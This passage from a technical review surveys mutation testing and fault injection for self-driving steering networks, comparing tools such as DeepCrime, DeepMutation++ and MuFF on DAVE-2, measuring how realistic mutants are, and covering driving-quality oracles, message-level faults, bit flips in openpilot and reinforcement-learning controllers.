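DeepMetis was tested on a network that reads handwritten digits and on one that estimates where an eye is looking. The eye-gaze network is more like a steering network because it also outputs angles. An error of more than 5 degrees counted as a failure for that network.

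| Task | Average score before | Average score after | Inputs added per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 2% | 89% | 19 |
| Eye gaze | 29% | 68% | 517 |

The standard test sets already scored 100% and 92.5%, so Riccio and colleagues lowered the starting scores by removing the sets' most informative inputs.

In a stricter experiment, Riccio and colleagues tested whether the new inputs help against faults that the search has not seen. They left out one mutant and generated inputs for mutants made by other operators. Those inputs killed the omitted mutant in 82% of runs (90% for digits and 71% for eye gaze). The results varied widely between mutants. For the eye-gaze network, the new inputs killed one mutant trained on too little data in only one run out of ten.

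For digits, the existing tool DLFuzz raised the score almost as far, to 85%, but needed nearly five times as many inputs. The main advantage of DeepMetis is therefore that people have fewer inputs to label. Neither task required a simulator, and Riccio and colleagues warn that running several copies of every mutant may be impractical for self-driving cars, where each test can require a simulated drive.

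### DAVE-2 under three tools

Humbatova et al. and Kim et al. both tested DAVE-2 on the same simulated Udacity driving data, with 9,792 training images and 2,432 test images, but came to different conclusions about which mutants are most useful.

Humbatova and colleagues used all the test images as the strong set. Their weak set was the 1,000 images on which 20 trained copies of the original differed most in their errors. The strong set scored 0.77 and the weak set zero with DeepCrime's mutants, a sensitivity of 100%. The scores with DeepMutation++'s mutants were 0.198 and 0.191, a sensitivity of 3%.

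That comparison favours DeepCrime because its kill rule requires a difference that is large relative to the spread between trained copies, and the weak set consisted of the images with the largest spread. DeepMutation++ was scored with a different rule, which does not account for the spread.

Kim and colleagues applied DeepCrime's kill rule and score to all three tools. They also gave DeepMutation++ the search for suitable strengths that they had built for MuFF. The search starts from 20 trained networks and makes one mutant of each. It then calculates the relative standard error of the mutants' performance, which is the standard error of the mean divided by the mean. While this is above 5%, the search makes 20 more mutants at a time, up to a maximum of 100. For example, if the standard deviation of performance is 45% of the mean, 20 mutants give a relative standard error of 10%, and the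 search needs all 100 to get below 5%.

The search tries a weaker fault if 100 mutants aren't enough or if the training images kill the mutant. If the images don't kill it, the search tries a stronger fault. The last mutants it saves are therefore the hardest to kill.

The table shows why these repetitions matter for DAVE-2. Disagreement is the share of training images on which some of 20 mutants of the same network steered within 0.3 of the recorded value and others did not. The third column is the average number of mutants the search needed to reach a stable result, where 120 stands for a search that had not reached one after 100 mutants.

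| Operator | Disagreement | Mutants needed |
|---|---|---|
| **DeepMutation++** | | |
| Multiply weights by noise | 33% | 84 |
| Shuffle weights | 75% | 98 |
| Block neurons | 31% | 98 |
| Reverse neurons | 46% | 105 |
| Swap neurons | 42% | 93 |
| Remove a layer | 27% | 20 |
| Add a layer | 100% | 120 |
| Duplicate a layer | 28% | 20 |
| **MuFF** | | |
| Weight inhibitor | 26% | 21 |
| Neuron inhibitor | 45% | 29 |

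Applying the same operator to the same network twice can produce two mutants that steer differently, so results based on a single mutant may vary widely. In an earlier run with fixed strengths, results for most of DeepMutation++'s mutants of DAVE-2 were still unstable after 100 copies. Removing or duplicating a layer gave stable results, but the training images could not kill those mutants.

MuFF's advantage is much clearer in stability than in disagreement. Its neuron inhibitor caused disagreement on more images than three of DeepMutation++'s neuron and weight operators did, but its average error stabilized after far fewer copies.

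Some of DeepCrime's mutants were also unstable. Even with 20 trainings per mutant, the average error was too uncertain for 33% of the mutants with a changed optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and 17% of those with missing data.

The sensitivities for DAVE-2 and the time needed per mutant were:

| Tool | Average sensitivity | Operators with usable mutants | Time per mutant |
|---|---|---|---|
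| DeepMutation++ | 40% | 2 of 8 | 44 seconds |
| DeepCrime | 50% | 4 of 7 | 11.1 hours |
| MuFF | 89% | 2 of 2 | 12.1 minutes |

The averages depend on very few operators. DeepCrime's 50% comes from two operators at 100% (a lower learning rate and a changed number of training passes) and two at 0% (changed labels and overlapping outputs). MuFF's average comes from the weight inhibitor at 77.5% and the neuron inhibitor at 100%. A score of 100% can be misleading, because Kim and colleagues assign it whenever the search finds no usable mutant with the weak set. This happened in their preliminary runs with the weight inhibitor on the driving data because every candidate was unstable on the weak images, so the score did not show that those images had missed a real fault.

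Across all four data sets, which also included digits, voices and eye gaze, MuFF's sensitivity was 60 percentage points higher than DeepMutation++'s and 25 points higher than DeepCrime's. MuFF made mutants 61 times faster than DeepCrime on average, and 55 times faster for DAVE-2. DeepMutation++ was 16 times faster than MuFF for DAVE-2, but it doesn't check whether its mutants are stable or killable.

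MuFF is fast, but it does not replace DeepCrime. Kim and colleagues compared neuron activity patterns in the two tools' mutants and found that MuFF's resembled one another and differed from DeepCrime's. Tests that detect slightly weakened connections may therefore miss a network trained on mislabelled bends. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) directly measures whether mutants behave like networks with real faults, which sensitivity does not show.

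## How closely mutants resemble real faults, and what they cost

A mutation score is useful only if tests that catch planted faults also catch real ones. DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward called this assumption the coupling effect in 1978, proposing that test data sensitive enough to expose every simple error in a program will also expose more complex errors. Mutation testing usually also relies on the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption that programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes to it resemble their real mistakes.

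There is good evidence that mutants are coupled to real bugs in ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning*, by Zaheed Ahmed and colleagues at the University of Göttingen, cites three studies from 2014 to 2022 that found high rates of coupling.

### Why the analogy might fail

Panichella and Liem (2021), in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?*, doubt that either assumption applies to learned models. They treat the training algorithm as the programmer, the trained network as the program, and the training examples as tests the program has to pass. On this view, an operator that mislabels training images changes the tests instead of the program, so only post-training operators clearly count as mutation testing. But they consider some of those operators unrealistic, because a training framework would never suddenly duplicate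 a layer.

They also argue that "nearly correct" and "simple error" have no clear meaning for a network. A network that fits its training data perfectly has probably overfitted, so passing every test isn't the goal. Retraining alone changes a network, and the effect of altering one neuron depends heavily on which neuron it is. Some of the worst data mistakes, such as biased collection, don't show up in any single example.

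The argument about what counts as the program is mostly about terminology. When DeepCrime mislabels training images, the test images it is scoring stay the same, and a real team could make the same labeling mistake. A more serious problem is that "small fault" has no clear meaning here, which removes the usual reason to expect coupling, though researchers can still measure whether it occurs.

### Finding real faults to compare

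To measure how closely mutants resemble real faults, researchers need real faults they can reproduce, and these are scarce. Ahmed and colleagues cite Morovati and colleagues, who found that only 3.48% of GitHub issues and 2.93% of Stack Overflow posts about deep-learning faults were reproducible. A later group could reproduce only 52% of the faults in collections that other researchers had curated.

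The Göttingen group started with 221 faults from four public collections and kept 86. They left out faults that crash the program, programs without test data, and regression tasks, in which a network predicts a number instead of a category. The programs also had to run in a single software environment.

Three of the collections (DeepFD, DeepLocalize and defect4ML) contain faulty training programs and their corrected versions. The fourth, CleanML, contains flawed tables of data, such as Airbnb listings with duplicates and credit records with missing values. CleanML offers several ways to clean each table but no single correct version, so the researchers trained the same small network on every cleaned version and treated the version that gave the best performance as the fix.

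None of the 86 faults comes from a steering network, because the study excluded regression, and predicting a steering angle is a regression task. The study's networks classify things like handwritten digits, flowers and film reviews. Three of them recognise German traffic signs, which is the task closest to driving.

Some of the faults seem to be duplicates. DeepFD and DeepLocalize both include a six-layer network trained on 712 Titanic passengers, with the same two faults, so the study has fewer than 86 independent cases. However, many of the faulty programs are complex enough to test the coupling effect as DeMillo and colleagues meant it. The 25 programs from DeepFD contain 63 separate defects.

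### Coupling strength and overlap

The researchers made mutants from each corrected version, using DeepCrime for pre-training faults and DeepMutation++ for post-training faults. They used five trained copies each of the corrected network, the faulty network and every mutant. For each test input, they estimated two killing probabilities against the corrected network, m for the mutant and f for the real fault. Two measures compare them over all test inputs:

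coupling strength = Σ min(m, f) / Σ m

overlap = Σ min(m, f) / Σ max(m, f)

Suppose three images kill a mutant with probabilities 1.0, 0.4 and 0, and reveal the real fault with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 1.0. The smaller probabilities for each image add up to 1.2. Dividing by the mutant's total of 1.4 gives a coupling strength of about 0.86, and dividing by the total of the larger probabilities, 2.6, gives an overlap of about 0.46. Images that kill this mutant usually reveal the real fault too. But the third image always reveals the fault and never kills the mutant, so a tester who relied on the mutant would have no reason to include it.

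Coupling strength can also be high simply because the real fault makes the network wrong on almost every input, in which case nearly any mutant will be strongly coupled to it. Overlap is a stricter measure because it also accounts for inputs that reveal only the real fault.

### Which mutants are more realistic

DeepMutation++ had two chances to match DeepCrime. In one, the researchers applied its default strength, which alters 1% of neurons or weights, five times to each network. In the other, they used five strengths from 1% to 100%. The last two columns count the faults for which DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median:

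| Collection | Faults available | Faults used | DeepCrime highest on coupling strength | DeepCrime highest on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleanML | 23 | 19 | 15 | 14 |
| DeepFD | 58 | 25 | 15 | 20 |
| DeepLocalize | 40 | 18 | 8 | 13 |
| defect4ML | 100 | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Total | 221 | 86 | 56 | 64 |

These counts slightly favour DeepCrime because the researchers counted every tie as a win for it. They added significance tests that don't depend on how ties are counted in a revised version of the paper, and DeepCrime's advantage was significant on both measures (p < 0.001).

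Most pre-training operators had a typical coupling strength above 0.5. The best three, at about 0.6, were removing the validation data (examples held back to monitor training), changing the batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update), and removing the constant that a layer adds to its outputs. The best post-training operator, blocking neurons, reached about 0.5. Removing, adding or duplicating a layer scored lowest.

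Panichella and Liem were therefore right that duplicating layers is unrealistic. But the mutation operators applied before training, which they hesitated to call mutation testing, resemble real faults most closely.

Overlap was low for both kinds of mutant. Typical values for pre-training operators ranged from about 0.15 for changed starting weights to 0.25 for a changed dropout rate (the share of neurons that training randomly switches off). Reversing neurons, the best post-training operator, reached about 0.18. This is higher than the value for changed starting weights, although the paper's summary says the pre-training advantage holds for every operator. Some mutants came close to 1, but a tester can't identify them without already having the real fault.

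Mutants were least realistic for the data faults in CleanML, where overlap stayed below 0.4. This is relevant to steering because some known failures come from the training data, such as those of the DAVE-2 version that learned from a single road. The CleanML result is only a rough guide, however, because a shortage of bends in driving data is a different problem from duplicate rows in a table.

Two features of the comparison may exaggerate DeepCrime's advantage. First, DeepCrime searches for a suitable fault strength for many of its operators, while DeepMutation++ had to use fixed strengths of up to 100%, even though much lower strengths had produced trivial mutants of the Udacity steering network. Second, faulty networks and pre-training mutants both come from new training runs, but post-training mutants don't, so some of the similarity between faulty networks and pre-training mutants may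 come from retraining alone. Comparing the faulty networks with retrained copies of the corrected network would show how much.

The study also left out MuFF because it has only two operators. MuFF was best at distinguishing strong test sets from weak ones for DAVE-2, but it is still unknown whether its gentler mutants resemble real faults.

### The price of realism

Pre-training mutants are slow to produce because each one needs several training runs. Ahmed and colleagues cite an estimate that post-training mutation is about 150 times faster. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning*, published by the Göttingen group in April 2026, notes that DeepCrime needed more than 123 hours for LeNet-5, for example, which is a small digit classifier. Kim and colleagues measured 11.1 hours per mutant for DAVE-2, so 100 mutants would take about 46 days on the same hardware.

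Running the mutants also takes time. In another example from the paper, researchers ran nearly 5,000 mutants on 10,000 test inputs each, and the experiment took about three weeks on a powerful server.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend that teams that can't do many training runs make a few pre-training mutants with the best operators and add post-training mutants that alter neurons or weights.

### Making fewer mutants

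The Göttingen group's selection method keeps only the operator settings that tend to produce good mutants. It measures realism by overlap, and adds a measure of how hard a mutant is to kill:

resistance = (1 − S) × (1 − C)

A mutant's resistance is (1 − S) × (1 − C), where S is its average killing probability over all test inputs and C is the average share of all mutants killed by the inputs that kill it. If S is 0.1 and C is 0.3, the resistance is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Mutants score lower when the inputs that kill them also kill almost all mutants, since those inputs are easy to find.

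The researchers grouped mutants with similar settings, such as removing 5% to 15% of the training data. They kept a group if at least a quarter of its mutants reached the median on both realism and resistance. They derived the selection from 62 of the real faults and tested it on the other 24, which came from defect4ML. The selection cut the number of mutants by 55.6%, from 4,939 to 2,194. At five training runs per mutant, that saves 13,725 runs.

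Median realism and resistance hardly changed, but discarding mutants at random would also have left them about the same. The number of good mutants kept, meaning those that reached both medians, is a better test. Their share rose from 22.1% to 26.6%, so about 584 of the original 1,092 remained. A random cut of the same size would have kept about 485. The selection is therefore better than chance, but it still discards almost half of the good mutants.

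The selection may also transfer poorly to steering. It drops every mutant made by changing the number of training passes, although that was one of only two DeepCrime operators that could distinguish strong test images from weak ones for DAVE-2. It keeps some settings of the two operators that could not, which change labels and make outputs overlap. A team working on steering would have to derive its own selection, which requires first training the full set of mutants.

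### Running mutants faster

Other methods mainly speed up post-training mutation. Lyons and Ghanbari (2025), in *On Accelerating Deep Neural Network Mutation Analysis by Neuron and Mutant Clustering*, tried two kinds of grouping on eight small image classifiers. Neuron clustering groups neurons with similar weights and alters each group together, which produces fewer mutants. Mutant clustering makes all the mutants, groups those with similar changes in similar places, runs one from each group, and assigns its result to the rest.

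Ghanbari, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Lossless Acceleration of DNN Mutation Testing via Memoization*, avoid such approximations. If a mutant differs from the original only from the seventh layer onwards, its first six layers produce exactly the same outputs. Their tool, Mure, works like this:

1. Find the earliest altered layer in each mutant, and group mutants that can share the same unaltered layers.
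2. Run the original network on the test inputs up to that point and store the results.
3. Cut the unaltered layers off each mutant and feed the stored results into the rest.

They proved that this gives the same outputs as running each mutant in full if the operators don't add or remove layers and an unaltered layer always gives the same output for the same input. They compared Mure with two approximate methods on seven classifiers. DM# groups mutants by behaviour, and BSS uses only test inputs near the boundary between two classes.

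| Method | Average time saved | Average error in the mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron clustering | 70% | 27% too high |
| Mutant clustering | 35% | 2% |
| DM# | 64% | 3% |
| BSS | 89% | 5% |
| Mure | 45% | None |

The first two rows come from different networks than the last three, so the savings are not directly comparable. The error from neuron clustering is the most worrying because it makes tests look better than they are. Altering several neurons at once does more damage, which makes a mutant easier to kill. A true score of 0.60 would be measured as about 0.76. The 2% for mutant clustering is an average in which errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a single result can be further off. Ghanbari and colleagues recorded errors of up to 13% for DM# and 19% for BSS.

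How much time Mure saves depends on where the changes are. It cut the time by 76% on one image classifier but by less than 20% on two networks that process text. Altering 5% of neurons instead of 1% reduced the saving, but it stayed above 20%. The experiments ran on ordinary processors, and the researchers warn that rounding differences on graphics processors could slightly change the score.

For DAVE-2, the amount of computation Mure saves would depend on which layers a mutant alters. By NVIDIA's published layer sizes, the convolutional layers do more than 99% of the multiplications, so a mutant altered only in the fully connected layers would need less than 1% of the usual computation. But MuFF's weight inhibitor alters 5% of the weights at random across the network, which would almost always include some in the first layer and leave nothing to reuse. Mure can't reduce the computation for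 pre-training mutants either, since retraining changes the weights in every layer.

Mure also works only if every mutant receives the same images as the original. Recorded images meet this condition, but in a closed-loop test each mutant steers differently and soon receives different images, so the stored results no longer apply. BSS has a more basic problem because it samples from the boundary between classes, which steering networks don't have.

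## Mutation testing of the whole driving system

A mutated steering network can give a different angle for every recorded image and still drive acceptably. Under the hand-written rule from the bicycle-model example, δ = −0.5y − 0.3θ, a car with a constant wheel error of 0.1 degrees settles 0.2 m off centre. A mutant that halves both coefficients corrects half as much in any given position, so a strict comparison of angles would kill it. But the car drifts only to 0.4 m, where the weaker correction offsets the wheel error, and this is well inside the 0.9 m margin.

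Conversely, a mutant without the heading term gives the same command as the original whenever the car points straight along its lane. Tests that use only images from such driving can't kill it, but a car it steers weaves from side to side indefinitely.

Testers can avoid both mistakes by letting the mutant drive the car and judging how well it drives. They then need a rule for telling a bad drive from a good one. Checking only whether the car leaves its lane is crude, because a car can wobble for a whole lap without crossing a line.

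### Measuring the quality of a drive

Jahangirova, Stocco and Tonella, in *Quality Metrics and Oracles for Autonomous Vehicles Testing* (2021), looked for finer measures in research on human drivers, such as studies of drowsiness or phone calls at the wheel. They screened 2,270 abstracts and collected 126 distinct metrics from 281 papers. Most of these metrics apply a statistic to a measurement, and the most common was the standard deviation of lateral position.

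They kept 26 metrics, mainly ones they could measure in the Udacity simulator, where one car drives alone. This excluded metrics involving traffic or road signs, such as the distance to the car ahead.

To test whether these metrics match human judgement, the researchers had DAVE-2 and mutated versions of it drive three simulated tracks. They cut the videos into clips of 10 to 15 seconds, and 63 people rated the driving from 1 (very low) to 5 (excellent). The raters agreed only moderately with one another. Dropping the questionnaires with the least agreement left 96 rated clips.

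Of the 26 metrics, 25 correlated significantly with the ratings on at least one track, and 13 did so over all tracks together. The second figure is more reliable, because even a metric unrelated to the ratings has a 14% chance of reaching significance on at least one of three tracks. Average lateral error had the strongest correlation with the ratings, at −0.64, and accounts for about 41% of their variation.

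For some metrics, the correlation changed sign between tracks. For average steering angle, it was −0.55 on a lakeside track with gentle bends and +0.47 on a narrow, winding one. A car that steers a lot on a gentle road is probably wobbling, while on a winding road it may just be following the bends. A limit on steering angle that works on one road may therefore be useless on another.

### Learning an oracle from mutants

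Jahangirova and colleagues turned the metrics into a test oracle by giving each one a threshold. A car passes a sector (a stretch of road) if no metric is worse than its threshold. Ideally, the original network passes every sector and each mutant fails at least one.

Suppose the only metric is the largest lateral error. The original strays by 0.3 m in sector A and 0.6 m in sector B, and a mutant strays by 0.5 m in both. The lowest threshold that avoids false alarms is 0.6 m, so the mutant passes. If the tester accepts a false alarm in sector B, the threshold can fall to 0.3 m, so the mutant fails in both sectors.

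With several metrics, the tester has to set all the thresholds together and decide in which sectors the original may fail. The researchers used a constraint solver for this. The original must pass in all but an allowed number of sectors. Within that limit, the solver looks for thresholds that at least one metric exceeds in as many sectors as possible, counted across all the mutants.

The researchers made 50 mutants each of DAVE-2 and Chauffeur with DeepMutation++ and DeepCrime, and ran them on the lakeside track. They discarded 39 that crashed or crossed a line, since a simpler oracle would catch those. They learned the thresholds from DAVE-2 and its 28 remaining mutants, then tested them on Chauffeur and its 33. An alarm in a single sector counted as a kill. These are some of the results:

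| Metrics in the oracle | False alarms allowed on DAVE-2 | False alarms on Chauffeur | Chauffeur mutants killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 7% | 100% |
| 5 | 7% | 0% | 64% |
| 7 | 0% | 39% | 100% |
| 7 | 4% | 0% | 73% |
| 7 | 7% | 11% | 100% |

The paper reports detecting 73% to 100% of mutants with 0% to 7% false alarms. The 7% figure is misleading. It means that the unmutated Chauffeur triggered alarms in two of the track's 28 sectors, and because one alarm is enough for a kill, the oracle would kill the unmutated network too.

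The oracle caught 24 of 33 mutants (73%) with no false alarms, so it does distinguish healthy from mutated networks. But this was the best such result from 28 combinations of oracle size and allowance, and a tester with only the DAVE-2 results could not have known which combination to choose. Changing the allowance from 4% to zero raised the false alarms on Chauffeur from none to 39%. This is odd because a lower allowance should make an oracle more lenient. The cause may be the solver, which does not have to keep the other thresholds tight once one tight threshold catches a mutant.

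The oracles also made little use of the human ratings. Jahangirova and colleagues ranked the metrics by how much of the variation between clips each explained. Variation in braking was the best predictor of the ratings, but none of the oracles included it. Average lateral error came 22nd of 23, although the largest lateral error, which carries similar information, came second.

All the mutants in the final test had stayed between the lines. The study therefore shows that an oracle can detect worse driving before it causes a lane departure, at least on one simulated track. An alarm doesn't mean that the mutant drove dangerously.

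### Planting faults in messages

Mutating a network's weights or training data doesn't cover faults in how a system's components interact. In June 2026 Shin proposed safety-aware mutation testing, which temporarily alters the messages between components rather than the components themselves. For example, a mutant might delete an obstacle from the perception module's messages between the second and third seconds of a drive.

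Shin chooses faults that matter by starting from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that treats safety as a problem of control instead of component reliability. Analysts list the accidents and hazards they want to prevent, draw the system's control loops, and ask when each command would be dangerous. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) lists four possibilities: the system doesn't give a command it should, gives one it shouldn't, gives one at the wrong time, or gives one for the wrong duration. The analysts then look for causes, and each cause suggests a mutation operator.

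For a lane-keeping system, the hazard is leaving the lane. One dangerous case is a missing steering command at the start of a bend, which could happen if the lane detector fails to report a boundary. The corresponding mutation operator simulates this failure by deleting the right-hand boundary from the detector's messages for one second.

Shin distinguishes two ways to kill such a mutant:

- **A weak kill** means that the fault changes the controller's commands, such as the steering angle, but not the safety outcome.
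- **A strong kill** means that the car violates a safety requirement that the original system met in the same scenario.

Suppose the controller holds its last steering command while a boundary is missing. The car travels at 25 m/s in the middle of its lane. Once the boundary returns, the controller steers for the bend and corrects any error with the usual rule. The safety requirement is a lateral error below 0.9 m. The bicycle model gives these results for a one-second fault:

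| Where the fault occurs | Largest lateral error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| On a straight road | 0 m | Not killed |
| At the start of a bend with a 1,000 m radius | 0.42 m | Weak kill |
| At the start of a bend with a 400 m radius | 1.05 m | Strong kill |
| In the middle of the 400 m bend | 0 m | Not killed |

The last command is still correct in the middle of a steady bend, so a test must combine a sharp enough bend with a fault at the right moment. The error keeps growing after the fault ends. On the sharper bend, the car is only 0.78 m off centre when the boundary returns, but it is heading outwards and needs time to turn back.

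A better-designed controller could estimate the missing boundary from the visible one and the known lane width. If the fault never changed the controller's commands, Shin would treat the mutant as equivalent and describe the system as safe by design. However, this judgement depends on the quality of the tests. If a tester used only straight roads, the first controller would also show no change, and the tester would wrongly exclude a dangerous mutant, which could raise the mutation score even though the tests were poor.

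The rule can also require an impossible test. If any test kills a mutant weakly, Shin requires the test suite to contain one that kills it strongly. But a fault lasting a tenth of a second would move the car by at most 5 cm on the 400 m bend. A strong kill would need a bend with a radius of about 21 m, which no car could take at 90 km/h. The feedback corrects this fault on every road the car could drive, so the mutant ought to count as harmless.

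Shin suggests searching for roads and traffic that turn weak kills into strong ones. When the tests kill every mutant that isn't equivalent, the tester stops adding scenarios and checks whether the original system passes them all. This would give testers a rule for when to stop, but the proposal includes no experiments. Nobody has shown that tests which kill single-message mutants also catch real interaction faults. Weak kills would also be hard to establish in a simulator whose runs don't repeat exactly, because the commands can differ between runs without any fault.

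### Applying message faults to an end-to-end network

Shin developed the method for modular systems and says it could extend to end-to-end systems if testers can define messages between distinct parts. DAVE-2 has only two obvious messages, the image going in and the steering command coming out. A tester could freeze the image for a second, or delay, hold or offset the command. These faults imitate a failing camera, computer or steering motor.

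They don't imitate a misread lane, because DAVE-2 has no message that contains the lane's position. A tester could erase a lane line from the images for a second, but the network may still follow the lane by using the verge or a barrier. The tester could also alter the outputs of a hidden layer, but would not know which hazard the change represents.

Networks with richer outputs offer more places to plant faults. PilotNet passes a path to a separate controller, so a tester could shift or delay the path. openpilot's network outputs lane lines and the positions of other vehicles as well as a plan. But its recent models don't use those lane lines to steer, so deleting them may never change the steering.

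### Fault injection in openpilot

Engineers have long used fault injection, which means planting faults in a system to measure how well it tolerates them. The runs can look identical to those in mutation testing, but the aim is different. A planted fault that has no effect is a good result when testing fault tolerance, but in mutation testing it is a surviving mutant that the tester has to explain.

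Rubaiyat and colleagues combined fault injection with STPA eight years before Shin's proposal. They injected faults into the radar, lane-marker and vehicle-sensor data that openpilot used. They also used STPA to choose when to inject them. For instance, accelerating is hazardous when the car is less than two or three seconds behind the vehicle ahead and closing, so they triggered faults at such moments. They report that this covered more hazards than injecting faults at random.

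Their results cover openpilot's control software, not its network. The original vision software was not open source, so they built a simple lane detector and ran it on recorded road images, which they shifted sideways as the simulated car moved.

Hardware can also introduce faults into the network itself. Radiation or low voltage can flip bits in the memory that stores the network's weights as 32-bit numbers. Flipping the last bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it by less than a ten-millionth, but flipping the highest bit of its exponent changes the weight to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

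Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, in *Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software*, flipped two bits at a time in two networks and let them drive in CARLA. One was openpilot's, with 5.8 million weights. The other was Learning by Cheating, a research system that drives without a human supervisor. Most weights hardly matter, so the researchers ranked them by

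importance = (gradient × weight)²,

where the gradient measures how quickly the network's error changes as the weight changes. They then compared faults in random weights with faults in the most important ones:

| Outcome | No fault | Random weights | Top 500 weights | Top 50 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot crossed a lane line | 10% | 23.4% | 29.6% | 62.5% |
| openpilot went far enough out of its lane to count as a hazard | 0% | 0.6% | 8.8% | 16.3% |
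| openpilot handed control to the driver | 0% | 21.4% | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| openpilot had an accident | 0% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Learning by Cheating had an accident | 0% | 5.9% | 12% | 14% |

In mutation-testing terms, many of these faults would produce only weak kills or none. Crossing a line would be a poor kill criterion for openpilot, because openpilot crossed a line in 10% of runs with no fault.

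openpilot had far fewer accidents than Learning by Cheating, which has no safety checks. Schmedding and colleagues attribute openpilot's low rate to its habit of returning control to the driver when it detects a problem, so the figure depends on a driver who is ready to take over. The checks also caught fewer of the faults that mattered most. With faults in the top 50 weights, handovers became slightly rarer while hazards became much more common.

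### Mutating a path planner's weights

The weights in some driving software have a known meaning, unlike those in a neural network, so testers can tell from a surviving mutant which test is missing. *A Mutation-based Approach for Assessing Weight Coverage of a Path Planner* (Laurent, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2019) studied an industrial planner that scores many short paths and picks the one with the lowest total penalty. Six weights set the penalties for behavior such as hard braking, speeding and sharp turns.

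They multiplied each weight by 0, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 10 in turn, which gave 42 mutants, and ran ten scenarios. They compared each mutant with the original in three ways:

- The path rule counts a kill if the car's position differs at any moment.
- The safety rule counts a kill if the smallest distance to another object differs.
- The comfort rule counts a kill if the greatest acceleration differs.

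The scenarios killed at least one mutant of every weight under the path rule, but under each of the other two rules they did so for only four weights, missing the penalties for speeding and sharp turns. Removing the speeding penalty changed the path in just one scenario, in which two objects crossed closely in front of the car. The mutant escaped faster but came equally close to them. The suite therefore needs more scenarios in which the car would speed without the penalty. One scenario, driving straight ahead while a car passed in the opposite lane, killed no mutants, and Laurent and colleagues suggest removing it.

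The path rule resembles a weak kill, but the safety rule differs from Shin's strong kill. Laurent and colleagues set all three tolerances to zero, so the safety rule counted any change in distance, even one that took the car further from danger. They say the mutants are not meant to imitate real faults. The method measures whether the tests exercise each consideration in the planner's decisions, and the researchers left open whether such tests find more bugs.

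### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no recorded answers to compare its outputs with, so mutation testing has to evaluate its behaviour. A test is a starting situation or an altered environment, and the planted faults affect the rewards or the training procedure.

*Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) presents RLMutation, a tool with 11 operators. Some add noise to the reward or return an observation unrelated to the last action. Others imitate programming mistakes, such as failing to record the end of an attempt. The researchers tested the tool on two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander), with three training algorithms and 20 policies for each version.

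They applied three kill rules to the same policies, and the results show that a mutation score depends heavily on the rule used. The first rule pairs each mutant with a healthy policy and counts a kill if the mutant earns less than 90% of the healthy policy's reward in at least 80% of pairs. It killed 44 of the 68 combinations of fault, task and algorithm. The second, a statistical test on the rewards, killed 49. The third, which tests whether mutants differ from healthy policies more than healthy policies differ from one another, killed 57.

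Whether a test detects a mutant also depends on the environment. Tambon and colleagues varied the masses of the cart and pole, and the gravity and engine power in LunarLander. One LunarLander mutant, with a changed activation function, survived in the normal environment but was killed in four of eight test environments, all four with weaker gravity. Changing a car's mass or tyre grip might reveal faults in a steering policy in the same way.

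In *μPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) derived 15 mutation operators from faults that developers reported online and implemented eight. These include training too briefly and weighting future rewards incorrectly. They tested the operators on CartPole, LunarLander, a car-parking task and a simulated humanoid robot.

Their kill rule counts successes and failures instead of rewards. Fisher's exact test compares the failures of each pair of original and mutant, and a p-value below 0.05 counts as a kill. If the original fails 2 of 50 tests, a mutant copy that fails 10 is killed (p is about 0.03), while a copy that fails 7 survives (p is about 0.16). The mutation score is the average share of copies killed.

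Thomas and colleagues compared a weak set of tests, made up of starting situations that the original handled comfortably, with a strong set that a network had selected as likely to cause failures:

| Task and training algorithm | Weak tests' score | Strong tests' score | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 | 11% |
| CartPole, PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 18% |
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 | 60% |
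| LunarLander, PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 | 90% |
| Parking, SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 | 80% |
| Parking, TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 | 96% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 | 100% |
| Humanoid, TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 | 50% |

RLMutation's sensitivity was at most 4% on the two tasks that both studies used, because the weak and strong tests killed its mutants about equally easily. μPRL's figures were high partly because the researchers built the strong set using a separate failure predictor for each mutant. On the humanoid task, sensitivity reached 100% with one algorithm because the weak tests killed none of the copies, but the strong tests killed only 17%. The parking task is the closest of the four to steering a car. The strong tests for that task missed 5% of the copies with one algorithm and 47% with the other.

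## Proving bounds on a controller that reads the vehicle's state

To prove a steering controller safe for a range of starting states, such as all lateral errors up to 0.2 m, engineers must describe that range mathematically. This is easiest when the network reads a few measured numbers, such as lateral error and heading, or a short scan of distances to nearby walls. It is far harder when the network reads camera images.

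### Bounding the network's output

The first step is to bound the commands that the network can give for a set of inputs. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and passes it through a simple function, often ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Take a toy network with one input, the lateral error e, and two such neurons:

output = ReLU(e + 1) − ReLU(e + 0.5)

Let e be anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Both sums are then positive, so the output is always (e + 1) − (e + 0.5) = 0.5. Interval arithmetic, the quickest way to bound the output, tracks only the lowest and highest possible value at each stage:

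1. e + 1 lies in [0.8, 1.2], and so does its ReLU.
2. e + 0.5 lies in [0.3, 0.7], and so does its ReLU.
3. The difference is at least 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 and at most 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9.

The result, [0.1, 0.9], is an over-approximation. It contains the true value and many values that can't occur. An output of 0.9 would require e to be 0.2 in the first neuron and −0.2 in the second, but interval arithmetic doesn't record that both neurons read the same e.

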